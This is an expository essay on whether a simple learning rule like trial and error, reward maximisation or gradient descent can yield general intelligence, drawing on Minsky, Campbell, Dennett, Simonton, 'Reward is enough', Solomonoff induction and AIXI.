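# Whether a simple learning rule is enough for general intelligence, and what further mechanisms add

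## The question and the terms it needs

A learning rule is a procedure that changes a learner after experience. One example is trial and error with retention, in which the learner tries something, keeps it if it works, and discards it otherwise. The psychologist Donald Campbell called this blind variation and selective retention. Another is gradient descent, which engineers use to train nearly all of today's neural networks. At each step, a program measures the error in the network's output and changes every adjustable number in the network slightly, in the direction that most reduces the error. Both rules can be written in a line or two of mathematics.

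Some researchers hold that a rule of about this size can produce general intelligence, and that additions such as planning, memory and built-in knowledge mainly shorten its search. Others hold that no such rule can do it alone, because these additions change what a learner is able to learn. The argument is nearly as old as AI research. Marvin Minsky helped to organise the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that defined the field, and his status report of four years later, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (published in 1961), made much of the case for both sides. Melanie Mitchell, in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, points out that the report foreshadowed debates about intelligence that persist today.

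It isn't obvious what should count as a simple learning rule. Michael Nielsen discusses the question in "Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?", the appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. He favours looking for a simple algorithm, mostly because optimists discover more than pessimists do, but he does not believe that anyone will find a program for intelligence of under a thousand lines. Much depends on what one counts as part of the algorithm. Gradient descent can be stated in a line or two, but that statement leaves out the network, the examples and the measure of error, each of which can matter as much as the rule.

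### The parts of a learning system

A hall lamp with two switches should be on when exactly one switch is up. A very small neural network can learn this. It has two inputs (1 for a switch that is up, 0 for down), two "hidden" units in the middle and one output unit. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results and one further number, its bias, and passes the total through a fixed function that gives a value between 0 and 1. The lamp counts as on when the output is above one half. The network has nine adjustable numbers, or parameters: six weights and three biases.

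The architecture is the layout of units and connections, which stays fixed while the nine numbers change. The data are the four possible switch positions, each with its right answer. The objective is the quantity training should reduce, here the squared difference between the output and the right answer, summed over the four cases. The learning rule is only the procedure for changing the nine numbers. Gradient descent would work, and so might adding a little random noise to all nine and keeping the new values whenever the total error falls. An engineer can swap one rule for the other without changing the architecture, data or objective.

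Search means trying candidates until one passes a test. Both rules do this, since every setting of the nine numbers is a candidate. People also use the word for something that happens after learning, as when a chess program examines possible moves before playing one. That kind of search changes no parameters, so it is not a learning rule, though a system may well need it.

Failure can come from any of these parts. If the objective rewards a bright lamp whatever the switches do, the same rule will produce a lamp that is always on. If the data leave out the case with both switches up, they fit both "exactly one" and "at least one". The network's behaviour in that case will then depend on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well.

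The architecture can fail more decisively, by making the task impossible. Suppose the designer removes the hidden units and connects the switches straight to the output. Three numbers remain, two weights w₁ and w₂ and a bias b, and the lamp is on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, where x₁ and x₂ are the switch positions. With both switches down the lamp must be off, so b is zero or less. With one switch up it must be on, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and since b is zero or less, w₁ + w₂ + b must be above zero too. But that is the total with both switches up, when the lamp should be off. No learning rule or amount of data can find a correct setting, because none exists. Minsky similarly criticized the perceptron, an early neural network, because it could weigh the separate properties of a picture but could not extract information that lay only in their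 combination.

Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) explain in *The neuroconnectionist research programme* that the architecture defines the space of possible solutions, and training has to find good parameters within it. Designers can't leave the wiring entirely open, because the number of possible patterns grows too quickly as units are added. Just eight units can be wired in 2⁶⁴ ways, about 18 billion billion, if each connection is either present or absent.

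Large language models have the same parts on a far bigger scale, and engineers train them in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the data are a very large collection of text, and the objective is to give a high probability to whichever piece of text comes next. Nobody has to write out the right answers because the text already contains them.

Reinforcement learning uses a reward signal instead of right answers. Minsky gives a minimal version, in which an animal turns right with probability p and a trainer wants it to turn right more often. After each rewarded right turn, p becomes θp + (1 − θ), where θ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With θ at 0.9, two rewards take p from 0.5 to 0.55 and then to 0.595. The trainer has to recognise success but need not know how to achieve it. With a language model, a person or a program scores the model's answers, and training makes the high-scoring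 ones more likely. Engineers usually do this by gradient descent, as in pretraining, so switching to reinforcement learning changes the objective and the data much more than the way the parameters are updated.

### General intelligence

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) cites Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who summarized about seventy definitions of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and what it has experienced. Skill alone reveals little about a system, because an experimenter with unlimited training data, or unlimited freedom to build in knowledge, can produce any level of skill at a task.

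The choice of definition alone nearly settles the dispute. Suppose a mechanism lets a learner reach the same final competence with a thousandth of the data. The learner is no more intelligent than before by Legg and Hutter's summary, but much more intelligent by Chollet's definition. Under Chollet's definition, a mechanism that "only speeds things up" can therefore add a great deal to intelligence.

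General intelligence here means the ability to learn to perform well across the range of tasks that people can manage, including tasks for which neither the learner nor its designers prepared. It seems better to separate this competence from efficiency, which is how much experience and computation the learning takes, so that the definition does not settle whether a simple learning rule is enough. The restriction to human tasks follows Chollet, who does not think that competence at every task in the universe is a reasonable goal. Minsky had already remarked that no system for generalising from experience will work well in all possible universes.

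### Three senses of "suffices"

The claim that a simple rule suffices may mean that it would eventually succeed with no limit on trials, data or computation. Minsky grants this for the large class of problems in which a solution exists and there is a systematic way to check a proposed one. A blind process that tries every possibility will find the solution, and "in one sense all such problems are trivial". Much of what people do for a living lacks the kind of check that chess and theorem-proving have. The search also fails if the solution is not among the candidates, as with the lamp network without hidden units.

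When engineers say a simple learning rule is enough for general intelligence, they usually mean enough with resources somebody could actually assemble, which is a stronger claim than sufficiency with unlimited resources. A mathematical proof can settle the claim about unlimited resources, but the practical claim has to be tested against measured costs, and the answer can change as computers get cheaper.

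Another claim, this one about biology, is that a simple learning rule explains how brains produce general intelligence. It could be false even if a machine running on such a rule matched people at everything. Nielsen describes one experiment that supports the claim, reported by Mriganka Sur's team in 2000. The team rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, which normally handles hearing. The region developed columns of cells that responded to visual direction, like those in the visual cortex but less orderly, and the ferrets learned to respond differently to lights from different directions. This suggests that different parts of the cortex share some principle of learning. Nielsen calls the support limited because the tests measured only very crude vision.

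But the brain has hundreds of regions with different structures and functions, and by the 1980s Minsky had come to attribute intelligence to that diversity and to deny that any single principle lay behind it. The two observations may be compatible. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) proposes that the brain optimises many different objectives, which vary between regions and over development. If so, a common learning rule could still serve all of them, and the question "is it simple?" could have opposite answers for the rule and for the objectives.

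Comparing artificial networks with brain recordings has not settled the question either. According to *Beyond the reducing valve* (2026), a large comparison found that models with quite different architectures and objectives predict the brain's visual responses about equally well. A good match to the recordings is therefore weak evidence that the brain learns the way the network did.

### Minsky's case for both sides

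Minsky divides the problem of building an intelligent machine into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. Search is the basis, and he presents most of the others as ways to reduce it. Pattern recognition sorts problems into kinds, so that a machine applies each method only where it is likely to work. Learning directs the search towards what worked on similar problems before. Induction, which he treats more tentatively, would let a machine build a model of its surroundings and draw conclusions about events it has never encountered.

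Planning reduces the number of trials the most. Suppose a problem takes twenty steps and offers ten options at each. Trying every path takes 10²⁰ trials. If the machine can identify four intermediate goals, the search breaks into five stretches of four steps, each with 10⁴ paths. Because the machine can finish one stretch before starting the next, the numbers of paths add instead of multiplying, and the total is 50,000 trials. Even if the machine tried a million useless plans before finding a good one, it would still need fewer trials by a factor of billions.

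Minsky doubted that "any one simple mechanism" would yield an efficient and general problem-solving machine, even though his account so far, with one basic process and a set of devices that save it effort, could support the view that a simple process is enough. His example was hill-climbing, which repeatedly takes whichever small step improves the result most and is closely related to gradient descent. He expected an intelligent machine to need many different mechanisms arranged in hierarchies, and he thought all simple, unitary schemes would fail rather sharply at some modest level of difficulty. He still held this view decades later. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) complained that a scientific education conditions people to expect a compact explanation of everything, including intelligence.

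The word "efficient" is important to that doubt. Minsky had already conceded that blind search eventually solves any well-defined problem, so he was denying only that a simple process suffices in practice, where resources are limited.

One of his forecasts now looks wrong. He expected that networks starting from minimal structure would never threaten to compete with deliberately designed programs, but by the late 2010s, as Chollet describes it, deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) had a near-monopoly in AI. It is less clear how far this counts against the broader doubt. Today's language models are hardly minimal-structure systems, since they have elaborate architectures and go through several stages of training, and it takes some work to determine how much of their success comes from the learning rule.

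### Reach and cost

A learner's reach is the set of solutions it could find with unlimited trials, data and computation. The resource requirement of a solution within that reach is the amount of trials, data and computation the learner needs to find it. We can then ask whether a proposed mechanism lowers resource requirements, extends reach, or does both. Hidden units extend the lamp network's reach. Intermediate goals greatly reduce the resources an exhaustive search needs without changing its reach.

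Reach is a property of the whole learner, including its learning rule as well as its architecture. A rule that accepts only small improvements can get stuck at a setting that no small change improves, and more time won't help, even if a perfect setting exists elsewhere.

A mechanism can also increase speed while reducing reach. Minsky discusses the Logic Theory program of Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, which looked for proofs by working backwards from the theorem. It used rules of thumb and would never prove some provable theorems. Hao Wang objected that other methods would eventually prove every provable theorem in the same system, and with far less machine effort on the problems the three had tried. Minsky replied that Wang's procedure could not use earlier results and was therefore sure to degrade once the problems became complicated enough. He thought complete reach was worth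 little if the effort required grew out of control.

The test can be hard to apply, as the same program shows. Some of its rules of thumb brought no significant overall improvement but changed which problems it could solve. The computer's memory was filling up, so these rules might have changed the program's reach, or only what it could solve within the available memory. When a learner with some mechanism succeeds where the plain learner fails, both explanations usually fit. Telling them apart takes either a proof, like the one for the lamp, or giving the plain learner much more time to see if it catches up.

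The number of trials a learner needs matters as well as its reach, because resources are always limited. A learner that can run only B trials will find only those solutions within its reach that take B trials or fewer. For example, a trivial program that searches every path through checkers or chess has perfect play within its reach, but it could not finish in any practical time. Minsky put the number of move choices in such a search at about 10⁴⁰ for checkers and 10¹²⁰ for chess. A machine that examined a billion billion choices every second would need 10²² seconds for checkers, more than twenty thousand times the age of the universe. For chess, Minsky imagined turning every particle in the galaxy into one parallel computer running at the frequency of hard cosmic rays, and the search would still take impossibly long.

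Some speed-ups help much more than others. With ten options per step, a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further in the same time. In Minsky's planning example, four intermediate goals make a twenty-step problem take about as much searching as one of four or five steps. He described this as reducing the search time by a fractional exponent, whereas faster hardware reduces it only by a fraction. So additional mechanisms could "mainly shorten the search" and still be indispensable. Someone could accept that a simple rule is enough in principle for general intelligence and still agree with Minsky that nobody will achieve it without the other mechanisms.

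## Trial and error as the basic process

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden boxes, one at a time, with food outside. A cat could open the door by moving a latch, but it had no way of knowing this. It clawed, bit and squeezed at whatever it could reach until some movement happened to work the latch. As Thorndike put the same cat back in the box again and again, it gradually stopped doing the things that hadn't helped and got out sooner. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) generalized such results into the law of effect. When an animal responds to a situation in several ways, the responses closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, and the animal is more likely to repeat them when it recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection, and stronger satisfaction or discomfort changes it more.

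Thorndike thought the process was automatic. As the psychologist Eliot Hearst explains, the cat comes to feel like moving the latch when it is in the box, without expecting anything when it does so or associating the box with the idea of food.

The law covers only half of trial and error. It predicts which responses will become more frequent once the cat has made them, but satisfaction can't strengthen a response the cat has never made. The first successful movement has to come from something else, which in the box was the cat's undirected struggling.

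### Campbell's four premises

In 1960, Donald Campbell published his theory of blind variation and selective retention, which holds that producing variants and keeping the ones that work explains much more than animal habits. Cziko (1995), in *Without Miracles*, quotes the theory's four premises. The first is that this process is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge", and to every improvement in how well a system fits its environment. The second is that the process needs a source of variation, a consistent way of selecting, and a way to preserve or copy whatever survives. Campbell added that variation and preservation conflict, so each must be compromised.

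On their own, these two premises look false, because people don't try things at random. A mechanic whose customer's car won't start does not begin by checking the muffler. Campbell's other two premises address this. The first is that every shortcut past blind trial and error was itself found through blind trial and error. The mechanic can skip the muffler because of what somebody once learned by guessing and checking. The second is that the shortcut still uses blind variation and selection at some level of its own operation, as a substitute for physically exploring the world or for the survival and death of organisms.

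Cziko illustrates this with a blind man who has to find his way out of a strange house. With only his hands to guide him, he bumps into furniture and may fall down the stairs. With a long cane he still has to guess, but a wrong guess leads to a tap instead of a fall. An infrared device that turns distance into pitch, with near objects sounding higher, would let him scan the whole room from one spot and listen for the sudden drop in pitch that marks an open doorway. He still wouldn't know beforehand which direction will produce it. A hostage who has just pulled off a blindfold similarly doesn't know where to look for the door, which is why Campbell could describe even vision as a kind of blind search.

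Campbell arranged knowledge processes in a hierarchy of eleven levels, from genes to science. The lowest level is genetic adaptation, which works too slowly to help any individual animal. The second is problem solving without memory. The bacterium *E. coli* swims roughly straight while conditions improve and tumbles to a random new heading when they don't. Since it remembers nothing, it may set off again the way it came. The third is sensing at a distance, as when a blind person uses a cane or a bat finds the walls of its cave by sound instead of by flying into them. Habit and instinct are the next two levels.

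Thought enters at level six. Someone making room for a piano can look around the living room and imagine moving the sofa, and Campbell explained the apparent insight of Wolfgang Köhler's chimpanzees in the same way. At level seven, memory replaces the view of the room, so the buyer can try out arrangements while standing in the piano shop. The last four levels, which are social, are learning from what happens to others, language, the accumulation of culture, and science. Even imitation involves trial and error on this account. A child who hears a tune remembers it, then keeps trying to sing it until the sound matches the memory.

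The two premises about shortcuts should be assessed separately, because one can be true without the other. The formula for solving quadratic equations is a shortcut, and mathematicians may well have found it by guessing and checking. But a pupil who applies it just puts in three numbers and does the arithmetic, without searching for anything. Campbell's phrase "at some level" allows him to reply that the pupil learned her arithmetic by trial and error, or that her brain developed that way, but that is again a claim about the shortcut's history, not about how it works.

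The historical premise is stronger. Campbell accepted that most hypotheses are wise guesses and far from random, but he argued that a wise guess reflects knowledge somebody already has, and that "restraints on the search space do not explain novel solutions". Going beyond existing knowledge still requires trials. Cziko adds that old restraints can mislead, as the belief that everything revolves around the earth eventually did in astronomy.

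Even if all shortcuts come from blind variation and selection, and that process could therefore reach everything people have discovered, this gives little support to the idea that one small learning rule in a fixed architecture could do the same in a single lifetime or training run. The process includes evolution, which ran for billions of years and rebuilt the learner as it went. An *E. coli* that never evolved could tumble forever without inventing a cane. Campbell's arguments were also mostly philosophical and historical. He did no psychological experiments on the theory, and according to Cziko he admitted that it was very hard to test.

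### Explaining intelligence without presupposing it

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had a different reason for expecting to find trial and error underneath intelligence. *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* (Dennett, 1974) starts from the view that explaining intelligence is a fundamental task of psychology. An explanation that relies on an intelligent part without explaining that part leaves the task unfinished. For example, "The cat got out because it worked out what the latch was for" does not explain how the cat worked it out. Natural selection avoids this problem in biology by explaining apparent purpose without assuming any, and the law of effect avoids it in psychology.

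However, Dennett (1981) goes on to argue in the essay, reprinted in his *Brainstorms*, that Thorndike's form of the law of effect is too weak. An animal that learns only by this law has to try each response to find out whether it is any good. People, and even monkeys, often choose well among actions they have never tried. Behaviourists, the psychologists who wanted to explain behaviour without appeal to inner thought, protected the law by assuming whatever rewards it required. If a rat learned its way around a maze without food, for example, they might suppose that the reward was satisfying a curiosity drive. Dennett objected that they often had no evidence for such rewards except that the theory required them.

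His own repair was to let the selection happen inside the animal. He built up to this in stages:

- Natural selection produces animals with fixed, useful behaviour, such as spiders that spin webs.
- Some animals can change their behaviour, and natural selection favours those in which the right events, such as eating, strengthen whatever the animal has just done. Dennett called these Skinnerian creatures, after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner.
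- A few of these also have an "inner environment", a part of the brain that gives feedback on a possible action before the animal performs it. Natural selection favours the ones whose inner feedback tends to approve actions that would really work.
- The inner environment can itself change through learning, so that the animal gets better at learning.

The advantage of an inner environment, in a phrase Dennett takes from Karl Popper, is that it "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Nothing in the list assumes intelligence. The inner environment is only a mechanism that makes some brain events more likely to lead to action, and organisms with a bad one tend to die. The mechanism can sort brain events only by their physical features, so it can select useful ones only if those features correspond reliably to how the events would control behaviour.

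Dennett found the same arrangement in AI programs, where programmers call it generate-and-test. A generator produces candidate solutions, and a tester accepts or rejects them by stored criteria. A programmer may first describe parts of the program as "recognising" or "evaluating" things, but has to break each one down until the remaining parts do something as simple as picking the larger of two numbers. If the finished program runs, it contains no unexplained intelligence. Dennett concluded that cognitive psychology, the study of beliefs, plans and other inner states, is also bound in the end to versions of the law of effect.

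This goes further than his argument does. Every working computer program is made of unintelligent parts, even one that follows a fixed procedure and never tests a candidate. Simple parts are enough to avoid presupposing intelligence, whether or not one of them is a tester. Generate-and-test is much harder to avoid when explaining where a clever procedure came from, since someone or something had to find it. Even there, Dennett wrote only that Darwin's theory may not be the only one that avoids begging the question, but is the only one anybody has found. That is a good reason to prefer the theory, but it doesn't rule out a better one.

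### A phrase of 28 characters

Dennett (2001), in *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?*, argues that evolution can produce complicated things from blind trials because it keeps its lucky accidents and builds on them. A search that started again after each failure would be hopelessly inefficient. Dennett quotes William Poundstone's estimate of the chance that a monkey would type *Hamlet* by accident, which is 1 in 50 multiplied by itself 150,000 times. Some of what evolution keeps also makes the later search faster. Dennett calls these products "cranes" because they lift design by ordinary means, unlike "skyhooks", which would have to lift it by a miracle.

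A line from *Hamlet*, used in an example that the biologist Richard Dawkins popularised in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), shows how much difference keeping partial successes makes. "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL" has 28 characters, counting the spaces, and each can be any of 27 symbols (26 letters and the space). That gives 27²⁸ possible phrases, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰. A program that draws all 28 characters at random and starts again whenever the phrase is wrong will need about that many rounds on average. This is close to the number of move choices in Minsky's exhaustive search of checkers.

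Dawkins's program bred mutated copies of a 28-character phrase and kept the closest, but the arithmetic is easier for a simpler program that keeps the correct characters after each round and redraws only the others. Each wrong character has a 1 in 27 chance of being corrected in a round, so the chance that a given character is still wrong after n rounds is (26/27)ⁿ, and the chance that all 28 are right is (1 − (26/27)ⁿ)²⁸. The average time to complete the phrase is therefore about 105 rounds. Doubling the phrase's length would raise the average to only about 123 rounds, even though the number of possible phrases would rise from about 10⁴⁰ to about 10⁸⁰.

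The program draws characters just as blindly in both cases, so something else must produce the saving. Changing the scheme in small steps shows what it is.

| What the test reports | What the program does | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole phrase is right | Redraws everything after a failure | 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Whether each block of four characters is right | Keeps correct blocks, redraws the others | 1.4 million |
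| How many characters are right, but not which | Redraws one random character, undoes the change if the total falls | 2,900 |
| Which characters are right | Keeps them, redraws the others | 105 |
| Which characters are right | Redraws the wrong ones, but each correct one has a 1 in 27 chance per round of turning wrong | About 400 million |

If the test scores only the whole phrase, the gain disappears, even for a program with a perfect memory. A phrase with 27 correct characters scores the same as one with none, so the score gives no basis for keeping the correct ones. A good test is equally useless if the program can't retain correct characters. With the leaky memory in the last row, the program settles at about half the characters correct at any given time, and it finishes only when all 28 happen to be correct at once. The gain therefore requires both retention and a test that gives some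 credit for partial success.

All of these schemes can eventually find the phrase. They differ only in the time they take, which ranges from a moment's computing to many thousands of times the age of the universe.

The example makes trial and error look more powerful than it is in one respect, because a test that reports which characters are right must already contain the phrase. With such a test, a program could produce all of *Hamlet* in about 620 rounds, using Poundstone's figures of 150,000 characters and 50 symbols, but only if the play had already been written. In evolution, survival serves as the test, and nobody has to know the answer. Dennett also has to explain where the tests in his inner environments come from, and his answer is that natural selection removes the animals whose inner tests are bad. An engineer who wants a machine to discover something new likewise needs a test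 that detects progress towards a solution nobody has seen.

A better generator can also save trials. Newell and Simon (1976) described a problem solver with limited resources that produces possible solutions one after another until one passes. They said its intelligence consists in "making wise choices of what to do next", so that real solutions come up early. The language models that now propose proofs and programs for automatic checking can serve as such generators. Their proposals come from a great deal of earlier learning, so it is less clear that "blind" describes them.

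### What "blind" means

Many of the objections to Campbell's theory concern the word "blind". Its best-known recent defender, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, concedes that he is partly responsible. In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, Simonton (2022) retracts his earlier treatment of blind variations as random. A square-by-square search of a grid isn't random, but it is blind because the searcher doesn't know which square holds the target.

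Simonton now describes an idea by three numbers between 0 and 1. The first, p, is how readily the idea comes to mind at the start. The second, u, is how useful it finally proves. The third, v, is how much the person knew beforehand about its usefulness. An idea is blind to the extent that v is close to 0. He defines creativity as

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v),

so that a creative idea has to be original, useful and surprising together. An idea with p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5 scores about 0.41. The opposite of blindness is sightedness, s = p × u × v, which is highest for the routine answer that an expert thinks of first and knows to be correct.

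These definitions make blindness a matter of degree. When James Watson was fitting together the four bases in his model of DNA, he knew that one of four available combinations had to work, so v was about 0.25 for each. An idea with p = 0.5, u = 1 and v = 0.5 scores 0.25 for creativity and 0.25 for sightedness, so it is partly guided and partly blind. This removes much of the dispute, because Simonton can now agree with critics who point out that scientists make educated guesses.

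It also makes the theory look like a tautology. If creativity includes the factor (1 − v) by definition, highly creative ideas must be blind, and no experiment could show otherwise. Simonton acknowledges that the theory looks like one, and he agrees that anyone who rejects his definition of creativity can also reject the theory.

Campbell's claim was about knowledge in general, and *Without Miracles* quotes a reply made on his behalf to the charge that it is true by definition. We can imagine worlds in which knowledge grows in some other way, such as through prayer. Many philosophers have also believed that the senses simply absorb knowledge from the world, and if they were right, Campbell would be wrong. This seems a fair answer, as long as "blind" is defined independently of success. If a defender calls every process blind once it has produced something new, the claim does become true by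 definition.

Simonton makes predictions that could fail. When people don't know what will work, they should produce many useless variants, and quality should not rise steadily from one attempt to the next. They should also sometimes return to an idea they had put aside. Simonton reports that Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* show both useless variants and returns to earlier ideas. If a large, representative sample of creative work showed that highly creative people usually get their best ideas on the first try, the theory would be false as a general account of exceptional creativity. Nobody seems to have assembled such a sample, and Simonton grants that single cases can illustrate the theory but not confirm it.

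Liane Gabora, who studies creativity, objected in *Creative Thought as a Non-Darwinian Evolutionary Process* (2005) that selection requires several distinct variants that exist at the same time and face the same test. A thinker usually keeps reworking one vague idea from different angles instead of choosing among rival ideas. Each version changes how the thinker judges the next, so the versions don't face the same test.

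Simonton responds in part by no longer calling the theory Darwinian, a label he had added himself and which Campbell's 1960 article had avoided. He allows variants to come one after another, as they do when an animal learns by reward, and thinks that people can rarely compare several in their heads at once. This answers Gabora's point about simultaneous rivals, but not her point about reworking. If thinkers improve each version of an idea because they can see what is wrong with the last, quality will rise steadily, contrary to Simonton's prediction. Whether Simonton or Gabora is right about ordinary thinking is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between a painter and a mathematician.

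Some mathematical procedures start from a guess, measure its error and use the error to compute a better guess. Simonton says that the successive guesses don't count as independent blind variations, because each improves directly on the one before. Gradient descent fits this description closely, so by Simonton's standard the rule that trains most neural networks is not blind variation, although the engineers who invented it may have found it through blind variation. Campbell's theory and the success of gradient descent are both used as evidence that a simple process can produce intelligence, but they are evidence for different processes.

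### Is reward enough?

Reinforcement learning is the modern descendant of the law of effect. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, all then at the AI company DeepMind, proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve a single goal, maximising reward. If so, abilities such as perception, memory and language would not each need a separate objective.

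"Reward is enough" gives the example of a squirrel whose reward is to avoid hunger. To do well, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, control its body well enough to crack them, remember where it buried them and perhaps mislead other squirrels about where they are. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would similarly benefit from knowing about utensils and understanding enough language to learn that guests are coming. Even a simple reward calls for many abilities because the environment is so complicated. The paper also cites AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Its designers rewarded it for winning and gave it no separate goals for openings or for protecting the king, yet it became good at both.

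The paper claims that the abilities can be understood by what they contribute to reward. It separately conjectures that a powerful agent, learning by trial and error in a rich enough environment, would acquire them, and that this could lead to artificial general intelligence. The squirrel example supports the first claim but does little to support the second, since squirrels inherit brains and bodies that evolution had already shaped.

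Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that a single reward number is too little. Animals have several needs at once, and the researchers thought an artificial agent should also track its objectives separately. Suppose a robot can take one of three routes. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the second 0 and 10, and the third 4 and 4. If a designer combines the two scores into a weighted average, the third route can never come out best, because it always scores 4 and one of the other two always scores at least 5.

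But the designer could multiply the scores instead. The third route then gets 16 and the others get nothing, and the reward is still a single number. Silver and colleagues had already said that one reward can represent many kinds of trade-off. The objection is stronger when priorities change, because a robot that has learned only the combined scores has to start learning again, whereas one that kept speed and safety separate can recombine what it knows. Vamplew and colleagues also worried that an agent that maximises one number may sacrifice anything that number doesn't measure. That is a strong reason not to build such an agent, but it doesn't show that the agent would be unintelligent.

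The cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat objected that the hypothesis restates the problem. Saying that an intelligent agent does whatever brings the most reward only describes success, and the hard part is explaining how the agent finds such behaviour among all the things it could do. Dennett had made a related complaint about behaviourists who invented a reward for each thing an animal learned, and Noam Chomsky had attacked Skinner's account of language on similar grounds. If one can always name a suitable reward afterwards, explaining behaviour by reward rules nothing out. This objection applies less to Silver and colleagues when the reward is fixed in advance, as winning was for AlphaZero, because the conjecture then fails if the agent does not learn.

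Vacslav Glukhov, in *Reward is not enough* (2022), made the broadest argument against them. He traced the hypothesis to the economists' view of people as calculating maximisers and to the more radical forms of behaviourism, and argued that knowledge, perception, language and imitation are not secondary to the pursuit of reward. An idea's origins are a weak argument against it. His other point is stronger, because an ability can help a learner get reward even if reward doesn't explain how the ability works or how the learner acquired it.

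A reward specifies the learner's objective but no other part of the learner. The lamp network without hidden units would fail however large the reward for correct answers, because no setting of its three numbers produces them. Even where a solution exists, the form of the reward can determine whether the learner finds it in a practical amount of time. A program that earns a point for each correct character has the same best possible outcome as one that earns 28 points only for the complete phrase. Both would be "maximising reward", but the first can finish in about 2,900 rounds, while the second needs about 10⁴⁰. The hypothesis also doesn't specify what the learner tries first, what it can remember, or how it works out which of a thousand earlier actions earned the reward.

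Silver and colleagues accepted much of this. They offered no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need, and said the result would depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and the learner's inductive biases. They also acknowledged that one could construct environments in which learning fails. Their conjecture was about powerful agents in complex environments, and most of the disagreement over additional mechanisms is about what an agent needs to be powerful.

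## What a simple rule can and cannot do in principle

Silver and colleagues could not guarantee that their agents would learn. Mathematicians have described other very general learners, some definable in a single line, and proved what they would achieve. All of these learners search through computer programs, written as strings of 0s and 1s, and favour short programs over long ones.

### Solomonoff induction

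In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a general method for predicting how a sequence will continue. The predictor keeps every program whose output agrees with the sequence so far. A program of l bits gets the weight 2⁻ˡ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The predictor adds up the weights of the programs that would print 0 next and of those that would print 1, and predicts the symbol with the larger total. When the next symbol arrives, it drops the programs that would have printed the other one.

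Suppose the sequence so far is 01010101. One program, say 10 bits long, prints "01" forever. Another, 25 bits long, prints "01" four times and then only 1s. Both fit the data, but the shorter program has 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times the weight, so it affects the prediction far more. The weight of a sequence x is M(x) = Σ 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾, where the sum covers the programs p whose output begins with x and l(p) is the length of p. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(x1)/M(x). In the modern version, no program in the sum is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1.

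If a program of l bits generates the sequence, this predictor makes at most l mistakes, even if the sequence goes on for ever. A 1,000-bit program, for example, allows at most 1,000 mistakes. The program that generates the sequence is never eliminated, so the total weight of the remaining programs never falls below 2⁻ˡ. Whenever the predictor predicts wrongly, programs with at least half of the remaining weight were also wrong, and they are eliminated. Since the total weight starts at no more than 1, this can happen at most l times. Solomonoff later proved a similar limit for sequences that involve chance, provided that some program can compute the probabilities.

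The predictor cannot be run exactly, because its weights depend on which programs will eventually print the data. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of these. An engineer could approximate the weights by running more programs for longer, but would never know how much weight was still missing.

Even this learner has an inductive bias, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. If a 500-bit translator converts one language into another, switching languages adds at most 500 to the limit on mistakes. That hardly matters over a million observations, but over 400 it can make the guarantee worthless, because the limit can exceed the number of observations.

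### AIXI

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's idea from prediction to action, in an agent he called AIXI. He treated the environment as an unknown program that receives the agent's action and returns an observation and a reward. AIXI keeps every environment program q that agrees with everything so far. It then finds the plan π that maximises

Σ 2⁻ˡ⁽ᑫ⁾ × V(π, q),

where V(π, q) is the total reward that the plan would collect from q up to some fixed date. A plan includes a response to every possible observation. AIXI carries out the first action, updates its list of environments and plans again.

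The definition of AIXI fits on one line, but it includes a perfect memory of the agent's whole history and a search of every possible plan. Memory and search are two of the mechanisms whose importance is in dispute, so AIXI is not an example of a simple rule that works without them.

By construction, no agent earns more on average than AIXI when environments are weighted as AIXI weights them, but this does not guarantee that AIXI will do well in the environment it actually faces. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one leading to a steady reward and the other to nothing, and the door it chooses locks behind it. Without prior information, no agent can be sure of choosing correctly, and an agent that chooses wrongly cannot go back once it finds out. Hutter proved a more limited guarantee, that if some single agent eventually does as well as possible in every environment in a class,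 an AIXI-like agent that considers only that class will eventually do so too.

The choice of programming language also matters more for AIXI than for Solomonoff's predictor. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen language can give most of the weight to environments in which departing from a fixed routine permanently ends all reward. The agent then never departs from the routine, so it never collects the evidence that would prove it wrong. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this problem because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicts.

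Like Solomonoff's predictor, AIXI is impossible to run. Hutter also described a version that considers only programs of up to l bits and lets each run for at most t steps. A computer could run that version, but it would need roughly t × 2ˡ steps to choose each action.

### Levin search

Leonid Levin's universal search, published in 1973, is an ordinary program that anyone could write. It applies to problems in which a computer can check a proposed solution, such as finding a factor of a large number. It runs all programs in parallel, giving a program of l bits a 2⁻ˡ share of the computing time, and stops when one produces a solution that passes the check.

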